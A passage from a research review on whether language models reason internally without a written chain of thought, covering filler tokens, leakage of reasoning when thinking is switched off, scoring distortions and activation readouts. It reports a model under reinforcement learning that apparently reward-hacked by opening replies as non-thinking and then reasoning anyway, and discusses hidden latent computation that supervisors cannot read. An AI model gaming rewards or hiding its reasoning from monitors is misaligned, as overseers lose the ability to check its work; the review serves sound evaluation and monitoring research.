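Filler makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens is still limited to $\mathsf{TC}^0$. He et al. conclude that filler can replace a chain of thought only on tasks that a network can do in parallel. They checked this with small transformers trained to compose shuffles of five cards by writing out each intermediate result. The transformers got every list right, up to 128 shuffles long. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the written results,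 accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

So if filler raises a model's score on a task, as it does for some current models, extra room for parallel computation may explain the gain, but extra layers cannot. This assumes that the filler tokens are fixed in advance. If the model writes them itself and can vary them with the question, they may carry results as any other written step can.

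### Recurrence and latent reasoning

A recurrent network has a longer hidden chain because it passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a path can go along the text as well as up through the layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound of $O((L+T)\log D)$ on this chain, and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some recurrent designs are shallower than this suggests. Mamba normally runs one token at a time, but the same result can be computed in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues count only a moderate increase over a transformer.

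A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Four loops through the whole network make it about four times as deep.

Continuous latent reasoning can add far more hidden computation. In Meta's COCONUT, the network feeds its final vector back into the bottom layer without turning it into a token. If nobody can read those vectors, the bound on the length of the hidden chain becomes $O(LT_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$, where $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of latent steps. A thousand steps make the chain about a thousand times as long. Such a model could still reason in many successive steps if it were forbidden to write. He and colleagues add that it remains under the same limit as an ordinary transformer unless the number of latent steps grows with the problem.

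If a model can also store activations and read them back in later conversations, its number of layers and the length of the text no longer bound its hidden computation, because each conversation can continue the computation from the last.

### Short problems and trained networks

The theorems about circuit classes apply as inputs grow without limit, but test questions are short. Composing 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes only ten rounds, so the theory doesn't rule out a 94-layer network doing it in one pass, if its weights implement the method. For any fixed length, a large enough circuit could even store all the answers.

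He and colleagues trained small transformers to compose shuffles of five cards without writing anything, and gave them the correct intermediate result at every position during training. Networks with two layers could follow about 8 shuffles, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. An eight-layer network that follows 110 shuffles must be combining many of them in parallel, so the number of layers is a poor guide to how many written steps a single pass can replace.

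Networks can also fall well short of what their depth allows. In the same experiments, four-layer networks reached only about 25% on lists of 128 elements from another system of 60 operations, even though fixed-depth circuits can solve that problem perfectly. He and colleagues attribute the shortfall to training, which did not produce the right circuit.

The gap is even clearer in their test of Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They described the shuffling problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, and the prompt listed the result of every rotation from every starting orientation. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. He and colleagues say this agrees with their theory, but the models did just as badly on two systems of operations that fixed-depth circuits can handle. Lack of depth can't explain those failures. It probably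 doesn't explain the failure on four rotations either, since a two-layer network trained for the task could follow about eight.

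## Does forbidding written reasoning prevent it?

The limits on a single forward pass apply to a model that writes nothing before its answer, and very little writing is enough to escape them. For example, "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" is a two-hop question, because the model needs the first fact, that Tesla died at 86, to look up the second, that element 86 is radon. If the model replies "86, so radon", it has written down the result of the first step, so the test no longer shows that it can link the two facts internally.

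No method that testers use to stop models from writing out their reasoning works on every model. Prefilling is the most reliable, but many commercial models don't accept it.

### Instructions and thinking switches

Telling a model to answer immediately is the easiest way to forbid written reasoning, but it is also the ban that a model can most easily ignore. Baherwani and colleagues found that some models still wrote out their reasoning, particularly on harder problems.

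According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model occasionally puts thinking tags, which belong to its internal format, in the visible reply when thinking is off. A standing instruction not to think or reason makes this more common, so Anthropic advises developers to remove the instruction. Its main recommendation is to leave thinking on at a low effort level, but that doesn't help a tester who wants no thinking at all.

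Turning off thinking in a hybrid model often shortens its written reasoning without eliminating it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is a whole number of at most three digits. With thinking on, the model scored 63% and wrote an average of 11,394 tokens per problem. With thinking off, it scored 24% and still wrote 4,062 tokens per problem. The 24% therefore measures performance with shorter written reasoning and is almost no evidence of what the model could do internally. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the non-thinking mode of released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking.

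Further training can weaken the switch that turns thinking off. When developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good answers with thinking off, the model often scores higher afterwards in that mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of this improvement to leakage, meaning that training made the thinking mode's written reasoning easier to produce with thinking off. The evidence comes from interventions on the model's weights, activations and attention heads.

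Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret such gains. According to *Thinking Leakage* (2026), Gan and colleagues called the behaviour reward hacking. The model began its reply in a way that counted as non-thinking, which earned the higher reward for that mode, and then reasoned anyway. Zhu and colleagues saw a related effect in Qwen3-4B and thought training had unlocked a latent reasoning ability. *Thinking Leakage* objects that the model could already use this ability with thinking on. The objection seems right for tests of internal computation, since a longer written solution is not evidence of a larger latent capability.

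### Closing the thinking block

Many open-weight reasoning models mark the start and end of their thinking with special tokens. A tester who controls the model's text can insert the end token before the model writes any reasoning, which leaves the thinking block empty, or partway through the reasoning.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested both on four models in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, using four mathematics benchmarks and the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. They call the first condition "No-CoT". The table compares No-CoT with normal use, averaged over the five benchmarks.

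| Model | Accuracy with empty thinking block | Tokens written | Accuracy with full thinking | Tokens written, thinking and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 33.1% | 2,138 | 51.7% | 6,404 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 57.7% | 1,004 | 76.9% | 4,703 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.2% | 2,903 | 83.5% | 6,332 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.7% | 4,794 | 83.1% | 5,504 |

QwQ-32B wrote only 13% less with an empty thinking block than with a full one, and lost only 3.4 points of accuracy. In 60.3% of its replies, it later produced its own end-of-thinking marker, as if it had been thinking until then. The other three models rarely or never did this, but they too wrote far more than the 547 to 822 tokens they normally write after thinking, which already include some explanation. In studies of this kind, "no-CoT" means that the thinking block was empty. The model may still have written out steps in its reply, so a reader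 has to check how long the replies are before treating the score as a no-CoT score.

Cutting the thinking short had a similar effect on some models. Koh and colleagues used two published methods that insert the end marker once the model seems confident or its trial answers stop changing. QwQ-32B then produced a second end marker in 33.9% of replies under one method and 22.8% under the other. R1-Distill-14B did so in 16.3% and 28.4%, while the other two models stayed below 3%. On one set of mathematics problems, R1-Distill-14B never produced a second marker when it had ended its thinking on its own, but it did so in about 40% of cases when at least nine-tenths of the reasoning had been cut.

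The text before the second marker looks like the reasoning that the early exit was meant to prevent. Under one of the methods, when R1-Distill-14B resumed in this way on AIME problems, it wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before the second marker and 463 after it. The first part contained a median of 22 uses of "Wait", which such models often write when rechecking their work, and the second part contained none. Across 168 such replies, the length of the first part correlated with the amount of reasoning removed (coefficient 0.67).

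Koh and colleagues suspected that the model was paying too little attention to the inserted marker. They tested this by adding a constant to the marker's attention scores at every later position. In R1-Distill-14B, under the first method, the share of replies with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but it fell on many of the problems where the model had been resuming its reasoning. It dropped from 91.9% to 79.8% on 99 problems in one mathematics set, and from 84.1% to 68.2% on 44 in another. The leaked text had evidently helped the model reach those answers.

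Preventing the model from producing a second end marker did not stop the reasoning. Answers grew to 2,189 tokens, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%. A tester who looked only for stray markers would have wrongly concluded that the reasoning had stopped.

### Token caps and fixed formats

A token cap limits only the length of what a model writes. A twenty-token cap would stop a model from writing out a multiplication, but it leaves room for the intermediate step in a two-hop question, such as "86, so radon". Caps help most when the needed working is much longer than the answer. *Thinking Leakage* reports that Zhang and colleagues used a fixed cap to suppress reasoning when training a model's non-thinking mode. Tu and colleagues set no such limit, and their model's non-thinking replies were nearly as long as its thinking ones.

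Strict scoring excludes some of the remaining written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt accepts only the answer itself, with or without one of a few fixed openings such as "the answer is". Under this rule, "86, so radon" is marked wrong even though radon is the correct answer.

A fixed format can also shorten replies. When Koh and colleagues inserted the beginning of an answer box right after the end marker, R1-Distill-14B's average answer fell from 1,252 tokens to 136, with no loss of accuracy, though 136 tokens is still more than most boxed answers need. The model had already done most of its reasoning by then, so this result concerns control over the reply, not internal computation.

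On a commercial model, a required format usually constrains only the visible reply. A tester can require a data structure with a single numeric field, but a model whose thinking is always on can reason before it fills that field in. If the structure also has a free-text field, the model can reason there, just as it can use a Python tool as a notepad. Testers used to be able to force the model to call a tool whose only input is a number, but Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that this model returns an error for any forced tool call.

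### Starting the answer for the model

If a model doesn't accept a prefill, testers sometimes end the question with "Answer:" instead, as Greenblatt did in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. This constrains the model less, because it starts a fresh reply and can begin with anything.

Baherwani and colleagues measured how much difference prefilling makes. Each problem had five to seven nested arithmetic operations. In the first version of the test, the model had to write the numbers from 1 to 100 itself, as filler tokens, before answering. The researchers discarded every reply that contained explicit reasoning and scored the rest. They then tried doubling the number of worked examples and, on Claude Opus 4.5 only, prefilling both the filler and "Answer:".

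| Model and setting | Replies with reasoning | Accuracy on the other replies | Accuracy if replies with reasoning count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, writes the numbers itself | 61.1% | 67.4% | 26.2% |
| Opus 4.5, twice as many examples | 0.2% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Opus 4.5, prefill | 0.3% | 57.0% | 56.8% |
| Opus 4.6, writes the numbers itself | 90.4% | 90.7% | 8.7% |
| Opus 4.6, twice as many examples | 68.2% | 80.8% | 25.7% |

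The last column multiplies the accuracy by the share of replies without reasoning. Prefilling cut Opus 4.5's leakage from 61.1% to 0.3%, and its accuracy fell by more than ten points. The most likely explanation is that, without prefilling, the model reasoned mainly on the hard problems. The researchers threw those replies away, so the leaked reasoning itself did not raise the accuracy, but the replies left over would have come mostly from easy problems. Opus 4.5 probably doesn't compute much better when it writes its own filler, since in a related test with the word "pause" as filler, it scored 53.5% when it wrote the words and 52.5% when the testers supplied them.

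Doubling the examples was as effective as a prefill on Opus 4.5, but on Opus 4.6 more than two-thirds of replies still contained reasoning. A tester can't assume that a prompt that prevents written reasoning in one model will also prevent it in the model's successor.

### What happens to the score when replies leak

Discarding replies that contain reasoning can distort a model's score by changing the mix of questions. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and a model working internally would solve 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for a true score of 50%. If it writes out reasoning despite the ban on 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, discarding those replies leaves 400 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The measured score would then be 68%, assuming the model's internal accuracy on the remaining questions of each kind is unchanged.

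| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would solve internally | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Answered without written reasoning | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct among those answers | 320 | 20 | 340 |

If the tester discards the 500 replies that contain reasoning, the model scores 340 out of the remaining 500, or 68%. If the tester counts them as wrong, it scores 340 out of 1,000, or 34%. The model's ability is the same in both cases. The figures assume that, among equally difficult questions, the model is as likely to write out reasoning on those it could have solved without it as on those it couldn't. Without this assumption, the true score could be anywhere from 34% to 84%, depending on how many of the 500 questions it answered with reasoning it could have solved without it.

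The same effect makes Claude Opus 4.6's results hard to interpret. In the main comparison by Baherwani and colleagues, its score on the arithmetic problems rose from 61.7% without filler to 91.7% with it, by far the largest rise among the 13 models. The two scores cover different sets of questions, so the rise may not reflect better internal computation. The reported error margins, 2.4 and 3.1 points, match the standard errors for samples of about 410 and 80 answers, so the researchers apparently discarded more than half the replies without filler and more than nine-tenths of those with it. The roughly 73 correct answers with filler could all have come from the roughly 250 problems that Opus 4.6 solved without it. Counting the leaked replies as wrong would reverse the result, with about 25% correct without filler and about 7% with it.

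Filler appeared to raise Opus 4.5's score by 21.6 points when the model wrote the numbers itself, but by 11.2 points when a prefill kept leakage under control, which gives some idea of how large the distortion can be. Some of Opus 4.6's gain may also be real, but nobody can tell how much without a prefill. Its multiplication results are easier to trust because their error margins suggest that the researchers discarded few or no replies.

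A tester who can't prevent leakage can still report how often it occurred and the scores under both rules. To compare two settings, the tester can limit the comparison to questions that the model answered immediately in both. This sample leans towards easy questions, but it is the same for each setting.

### Reasoning that the tester can't see

All of these corrections depend on spotting the leaked reasoning, which is harder when a company runs the model and returns only part of its output. Greenblatt faced this problem with Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning users could not turn off. He reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and combined four measures:

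- He prefilled the start of the reply.
- He put twenty worked examples in the prompt, which greatly reduced how often the model reasoned.
- He limited the output to twenty tokens.
- He counted a reply as wrong if OpenRouter returned any reasoning with it.

In this setting, with filler after the question, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Greenblatt calls the approach somewhat hacky. He thinks the unusual format might lower the scores, but the model might also sometimes reason without OpenRouter returning the text, which could raise them. He puts the chance of a large overestimate from causes of this kind at a bit less than 10%.

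Greenblatt had good reasons for keeping that figure low. Gemini 3 Pro scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, which are very hard without written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than 95% of them correctly when it could reason, so a model that often reasoned in secret should have done much better than chance. Performance did not change substantially when Greenblatt tried a much higher cap, so the original cap was probably not cutting such reasoning short.

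Counting reasoning as an error can distort comparisons between prompts if the model reasons more often under some prompts than others. Gemini models reasoned much more often with some amounts of filler or repetition, so Greenblatt left them out of one comparison. In his earlier arithmetic test, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 53.2% to 68.3% when the problem was repeated ten times in the prompt, but fell to 31.8% when filler was added. The drop may be largely because the model reasoned more often and those replies were marked wrong, rather than because its arithmetic got worse.

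Temperature also affected whether the model reasoned. One question asked for the element whose atomic number is the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. At temperature 0, Gemini 3 Pro consistently reasoned about it, which made the test invalid. At 0.3, Greenblatt drew new replies until he got one without reasoning, and the model was right eight times out of eight. This resampling may also have a selection effect, here among replies to a single question, by favouring the occasions when the model is most ready to answer.

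In the comparison by Baherwani and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the arithmetic problems and 98.5% of the 4-digit multiplications right without filler, while GPT-5.2 got 23.2% and 33.2%. The researchers had turned reasoning off through OpenRouter but could not use a prefill. Discarded replies can't explain GPT-5.5's scores, because the error margin for arithmetic implies that nearly all 1,000 replies counted. The remaining explanations are a very large improvement in internal computation or reasoning that nobody saw.

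Two checks would help to show whether a model is multiplying internally or writing out its working. A tester can confirm that the API's count of reasoning tokens is zero. The tester can also make the problems harder, as with the four-hop questions. As the numbers get longer, a model that multiplies internally should start to fail well before one that writes out its working. Baherwani and colleagues chose 4-digit numbers because they considered 5-digit multiplication beyond frontier models without a chain of thought, so a near-perfect score on 5-digit problems would be suspicious.

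Even when a model's weights are public, the way a company serves it can also change the result. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplications right when Baherwani and colleagues ran it themselves and 99.3% through OpenRouter. On the nested arithmetic problems, it got 0.9% and 18.9% right, respectively. They attribute the difference on multiplication to the serving configuration, which could include anything from numerical precision to the prompt template. Unseen reasoning is another possibility, which a tester can rule out only by inspecting every token the model produces.

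### What developers currently allow

If a request leaves out the thinking setting, thinking is off on Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, but on from Claude 5 onwards, with its text hidden. A tester who reuses an old script and changes only the model's name may therefore compare a model that answers at once with one that thinks first, without seeing any reasoning from either.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a narrower way to turn off thinking in Claude Sonnet 5.5 than in Haiku 5.5. The Sonnet setting turns off thinking before a reply but still allows it between tool calls. On a question with no tools, the two models' settings should have the same effect. Since October 2026, testers have been able to check in advance which of these settings a model accepts.

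Older models that allow tighter control are being retired. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that Baherwani and colleagues could prefill, was due to be removed from Anthropic's API on November 30, 2026. The recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, does not accept a prefill.

Asking a model what it was thinking does not reliably solve the problem, since Claude Opus 5.5 may refuse requests that press it to repeat its internal reasoning in the reply. Some outside evaluators can read the reasoning directly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought from OpenAI for an evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. With this kind of access, an evaluator can check whether the model wrote out any reasoning before a supposedly immediate answer.

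## Why do meaningless extra tokens raise the score?

One model can get several different scores even after a tester has stopped every leak. Claude Opus 4.5 solves more competition problems when answering immediately if the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler between the problem and the answer. Early experiments found no benefit from filler in large models, but later ones found a benefit in many models. The benefit seems to have more than one cause.

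### Early experiments

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chain of thought helps merely by giving a model more forward passes. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, they replaced a 175-billion-parameter assistant's chain of thought with filler, a string of ellipses. Its length ranged from zero to that of the longest of 100 chains the model had written for the same question. Accuracy did not rise, and on some benchmarks it fell slightly, perhaps because the model had seen little text of this kind in training.

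These benchmarks left little room for a gain. A real chain of thought added 15 points on a set of algebra word problems but less than 5 points on six others, and it lowered the score on the remaining one.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose a task on which extra tokens should help. The network gets a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each total. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the last three give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. One layer of attention compares pairs of positions, which makes searching over triples hard for a small network that answers immediately. With enough dots before the answer, each dot can add one pair, and the next layer can look for a third string that cancels the sum.

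Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of 12 strings, networks given dots as extra tokens got every answer right, while networks without dots reached 66%, which is close to guessing on this data. The networks without dots did worse even though they made five times as many passes through the training data.

The networks learned this only when half of their training examples showed the pair sums written out in place of the dots. Networks trained on dots alone did no better than networks that answered immediately. In another experiment, later steps in the written examples depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning, and eight of nine networks failed to benefit from dots. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although later ones might. They also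 expected integer addition to be a poor use for filler in large models.

### Gains in recent models

Greenblatt's results in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* show that many later models do benefit, and that arithmetic is where they benefit most. Besides the 907 competition problems, he generated 3,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven operations on integers from −99 to 99. One of them is:

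```
(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))
```

The double slash means division rounded down. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each depends on the result of the one before, and only 77 − (−56) can be computed separately. Since filler tokens add no layers, a gain on problems like this suggests the network already had enough layers for the chain and lacked something else.

Each prompt began with ten solved problems and an instruction to reply with only the number. Greenblatt followed the real problem with either a line of filler ("Filler: 1 2 3" and so on) or more copies of the problem, and prefilled "Answer:" where the API allowed it. The table lists some of the models and the percentage of problems each solved.

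| Model | Arithmetic, nothing added | Problem stated 10 times | Counting to 100 | Competition, nothing added | Problem stated 5 times | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0 | 54.7 | 52.2 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3 | 36.7 | 35.0 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
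| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 24.8 |

With filler, Opus 4.5's score on 907 problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0%. Because a model gets mostly the same problems right with and without filler, Greenblatt used a paired test, which compares the two results problem by problem. It gives a p-value of about 0.0000004, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference. A test that treated the two scores as separate samples would give about 0.013.

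Neither method significantly improved the scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 on either problem set. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on arithmetic when the prompt repeated the problem. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which rose from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems. With so many comparisons, that gain could be chance, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 20.9% to 26.1% is very unlikely to be. Some models therefore had this ability before anyone discovered the effect, and earlier scores for such models answering immediately probably understate what they could do.

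Most of the benefit comes from the first few tokens. In a fuller series of arithmetic tests, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with the problem stated once, 55.1% with it stated twice, 60.4% with ten statements and 59.9% with forty. Counting to 30 helped nearly as much as counting to 100, and counting to 1,000 was worse than either. On the competition problems, the kind of filler hardly affected Opus 4.5's score, which was 51% with counting, 50% with dots and 51% with *lorem ipsum*, the mock Latin that printers use as dummy text.

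### Is the filler only a cue?

Language models are sensitive to wording, so filler might raise the score by acting as a cue that the problem is hard or that a correct answer matters. The original prompt even described the filler as "extra space to process the problem". When a reader raised this objection, Greenblatt tried other prompts on Opus 4.5.

| Prompt | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|
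| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no description | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| Filler promised but not supplied | 45.8% |

The description had almost no effect, and the same was true of promising filler without supplying it. This rules out the announcement as the cause, but the filler itself could still act as a cue.

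Moving the filler in front of the question tests whether it acts as a cue, since a cue should work in either place. Extra computation on the question can happen only at positions after it, because each position in a transformer reads only earlier ones. Baherwani and colleagues tried both places with Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" as filler. After the question, the filler raised multiplication accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7% and arithmetic accuracy from 45.8% to 52.5%. Before the question, the same filler gave 73.4% and 44.2%, changes small enough to be chance. For Opus 4.5, then, the benefit depends on having extra positions that can read the question.

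### Why a second copy of the question may help differently

Repeating the problem also adds positions after the question, with the further advantage that every position in the second copy can attend to the whole problem.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 model-benchmark combinations and worsened none. On NameIndex, a custom task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the benefit in these models came from repeating the content rather than the added length. Greenblatt points out that the study switched off reasoning modes but apparently did not force an immediate answer, so its scores are not strictly no-CoT scores.

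Repetition doesn't help every model either. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, repetition improved a GPT model's accuracy without reasoning but had no effect on a Claude Haiku model's.

Greenblatt's figures suggest that the two methods do different things in some models. GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points on arithmetic from repeats and only 1.2 from counting, as one would expect if it benefits from rereading but can't make much use of filler. The best Claude models gained about equally from both. They may use a second copy much as they use filler, although gains of similar size can have different causes.

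### Different fillers, models and tasks

Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including counting, prime numbers, digits of pi, random numbers, the NATO alphabet, animals, fruits, US states and ellipses. Each kind used the same sequence for every question. To compare 13 models, they used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler and put ten worked examples in the prompt. The table shows seven models whose answers they could prefill, so discarded replies should not have distorted the scores.

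| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | 4-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
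| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick gained from filler tokens on multiplication but not on arithmetic, and Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve on multiplication. A tester who tried only one of the tasks could therefore wrongly conclude that a model can't use filler.

A test can also miss a gain by using the wrong kind of filler. Counting filler did nothing for Qwen3-235B in this comparison, but all 17 kinds of filler raised its score on a third task, which was to count the variables in a piece of code. On multiplication, the best kinds depended on whether the prompt included worked examples. Random numbers and digits of pi were among the most harmful kinds with no examples and among the most helpful with five or ten, while the kinds that did best without examples did worst with them.

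The reversal is hard to explain if every filler token provides the same amount of extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues take it as evidence that the filler and the preceding text act together through attention. But the effects with ten examples are small. Adding 100 filler tokens changed Qwen3-235B's accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across the 17 kinds of filler, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Without examples, the average was 0.9 points but the standard deviation was 5.2, so the choice of filler mattered much more. In a separate ten-example run, accuracy was about the same with digits of pi (69.8%) as without filler (70.3%).

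Filler can also disrupt a model's behaviour. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplications without filler. Fibonacci numbers raised the score by 1.5 points, but animal names reduced it to zero because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote very long replies. Mixing animal names into the Fibonacci numbers had the same effect once the names made up a quarter of the filler. These zero scores reflect the change in format rather than the model's ability to multiply, so some of the smaller changes elsewhere, up or down, could also come from how well a filler keeps the model to the format.

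### Filler that cannot see the question

If filler helps by giving the network room to work on the question, the filler positions must be able to read the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B by masking attention so that the filler positions could not read anything before the filler. Those positions could then compute only from the filler itself, so their computation was the same for every problem.

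On multiplication without worked examples, the model scored 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with counting and 60.7% with masked counting. A second set of runs showed the same pattern, with scores of 41.8%, 47.2% and 48.8%. So in this setting, the gain can't come from the model working on the question at the filler positions.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a shift in attention or position. The position that produces the answer divides its attention among all the earlier tokens, so adding a hundred meaningless ones changes how much weight the others receive. The added tokens also move the answer further from the question. Either change might happen to raise the score without any additional computation on the problem.

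Masking requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the test on Claude Opus 4.5, which gains far more from filler than Qwen3-235B does. Filler placed before the question would also draw attention away from the rest of the prompt, yet it barely helped Opus 4.5. This suggests that the model's gain has a different explanation.

Even in Qwen3-235B, the cause seems to vary with the task. On variable counting, animal names work much better as filler than Fibonacci numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier on this task to predict the correct answer from the activations averaged over the filler. At layer 75, it was right 70.0% of the time with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. The filler positions therefore contain information about the specific problem, although a classifier can't show that the model uses it.

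They also copied activations at the filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying them at layer 30 or below recovered more than 90% of the difference in performance. This is expected at the lowest layers, where replacing the activations amounts to replacing the words. Copying them at layer 70 or above recovered none of the difference, which suggests that the useful information moves from the filler to later positions between layers 30 and 70.

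### Reading the intermediate results

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) provide the best evidence that some models work on the question while processing filler. They used two models with public weights and chose tasks with a clear intermediate result that they could look for in the activations. Each prompt had five worked examples, which also contained filler.

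| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations use nonsense names for variables. In one problem, *bec* is 50, *cad* is 2 × *bec* − 21, and the model must find 2 × *cad* − 29. It has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. The list also contains irrelevant variables. Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version.

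With filler, DeepSeek V3's score on the equations nearly doubled, whereas Greenblatt found no significant gain for the same model on nested arithmetic. This may be because an arithmetic expression already has its numbers in place, while the equations require the model to find the right variables first. Filler before the question gave no gain, as with Opus 4.5. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences did worse.

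Brauer and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see what happens at the filler positions. It converts the activations at an earlier layer into next-token probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. These probabilities show which tokens the activations most resemble.

When ten dots followed a two-fact question, the first number appeared mainly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum was usually missing, so the model had apparently recalled both facts and failed to add them. The sum was among the top two numbers in 21.7% of correct cases and 2.0% of wrong ones.

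For the equations, the middle value (79 in the example) was among the readout's top five numbers in 94.8% of the problems that DeepSeek V3 got right. When the researchers looked for each problem's middle value in the activations from a different problem, they found it only 1.3% of the time, so the readout isn't just picking up common numbers.

A value can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. To test whether it has an effect, Brauer and colleagues ran the model on two problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values, then copied the first problem's activations into the second run at the filler positions only. If the model doesn't use what it stores there, its answer to the second problem should stay the same.

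The transplant changed the model's answer to the second problem in 34.7% of cases, but the new answer matched the first problem's in only 6.4% of all cases. Most changes therefore spoiled the original calculation without fully replacing it. The first problem's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th among the tokens the model might produce next for the second problem.

A finer version of the test used two-fact questions with 50 dots. The researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where the first number was readable, which produced 93% of the effect of transplanting the whole filler region. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect.

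These experiments show that the model uses information stored at the filler positions. They don't by themselves show that this use accounts for the whole gain, because the model might otherwise have stored some of that information elsewhere. For DeepSeek V3, the combined evidence is still strong. The score rises only when the filler positions can attend to the question, the intermediate results appear at those positions, and changing them changes the answer.

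Such readouts could also help a supervisor who has access to the activations. Brauer and colleagues' procedure lists the tokens most strongly represented across the filler and has another language model guess what the first model was working on. With the better of two judges, it identified the intermediate results in 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions, without being told what to look for. But all of these tasks have intermediate results that fit into a word or a number, and none of the models was trying to hide anything.

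### How filler differs from a written chain of thought

Brauer and colleagues compared three versions of the equations task on DeepSeek V3, with 500 problems in each. The model answered immediately in the first version, had 25 dots before its answer in the second, and wrote out its reasoning in the third. When it answered immediately, the intermediate values all appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With dots, the values kept the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

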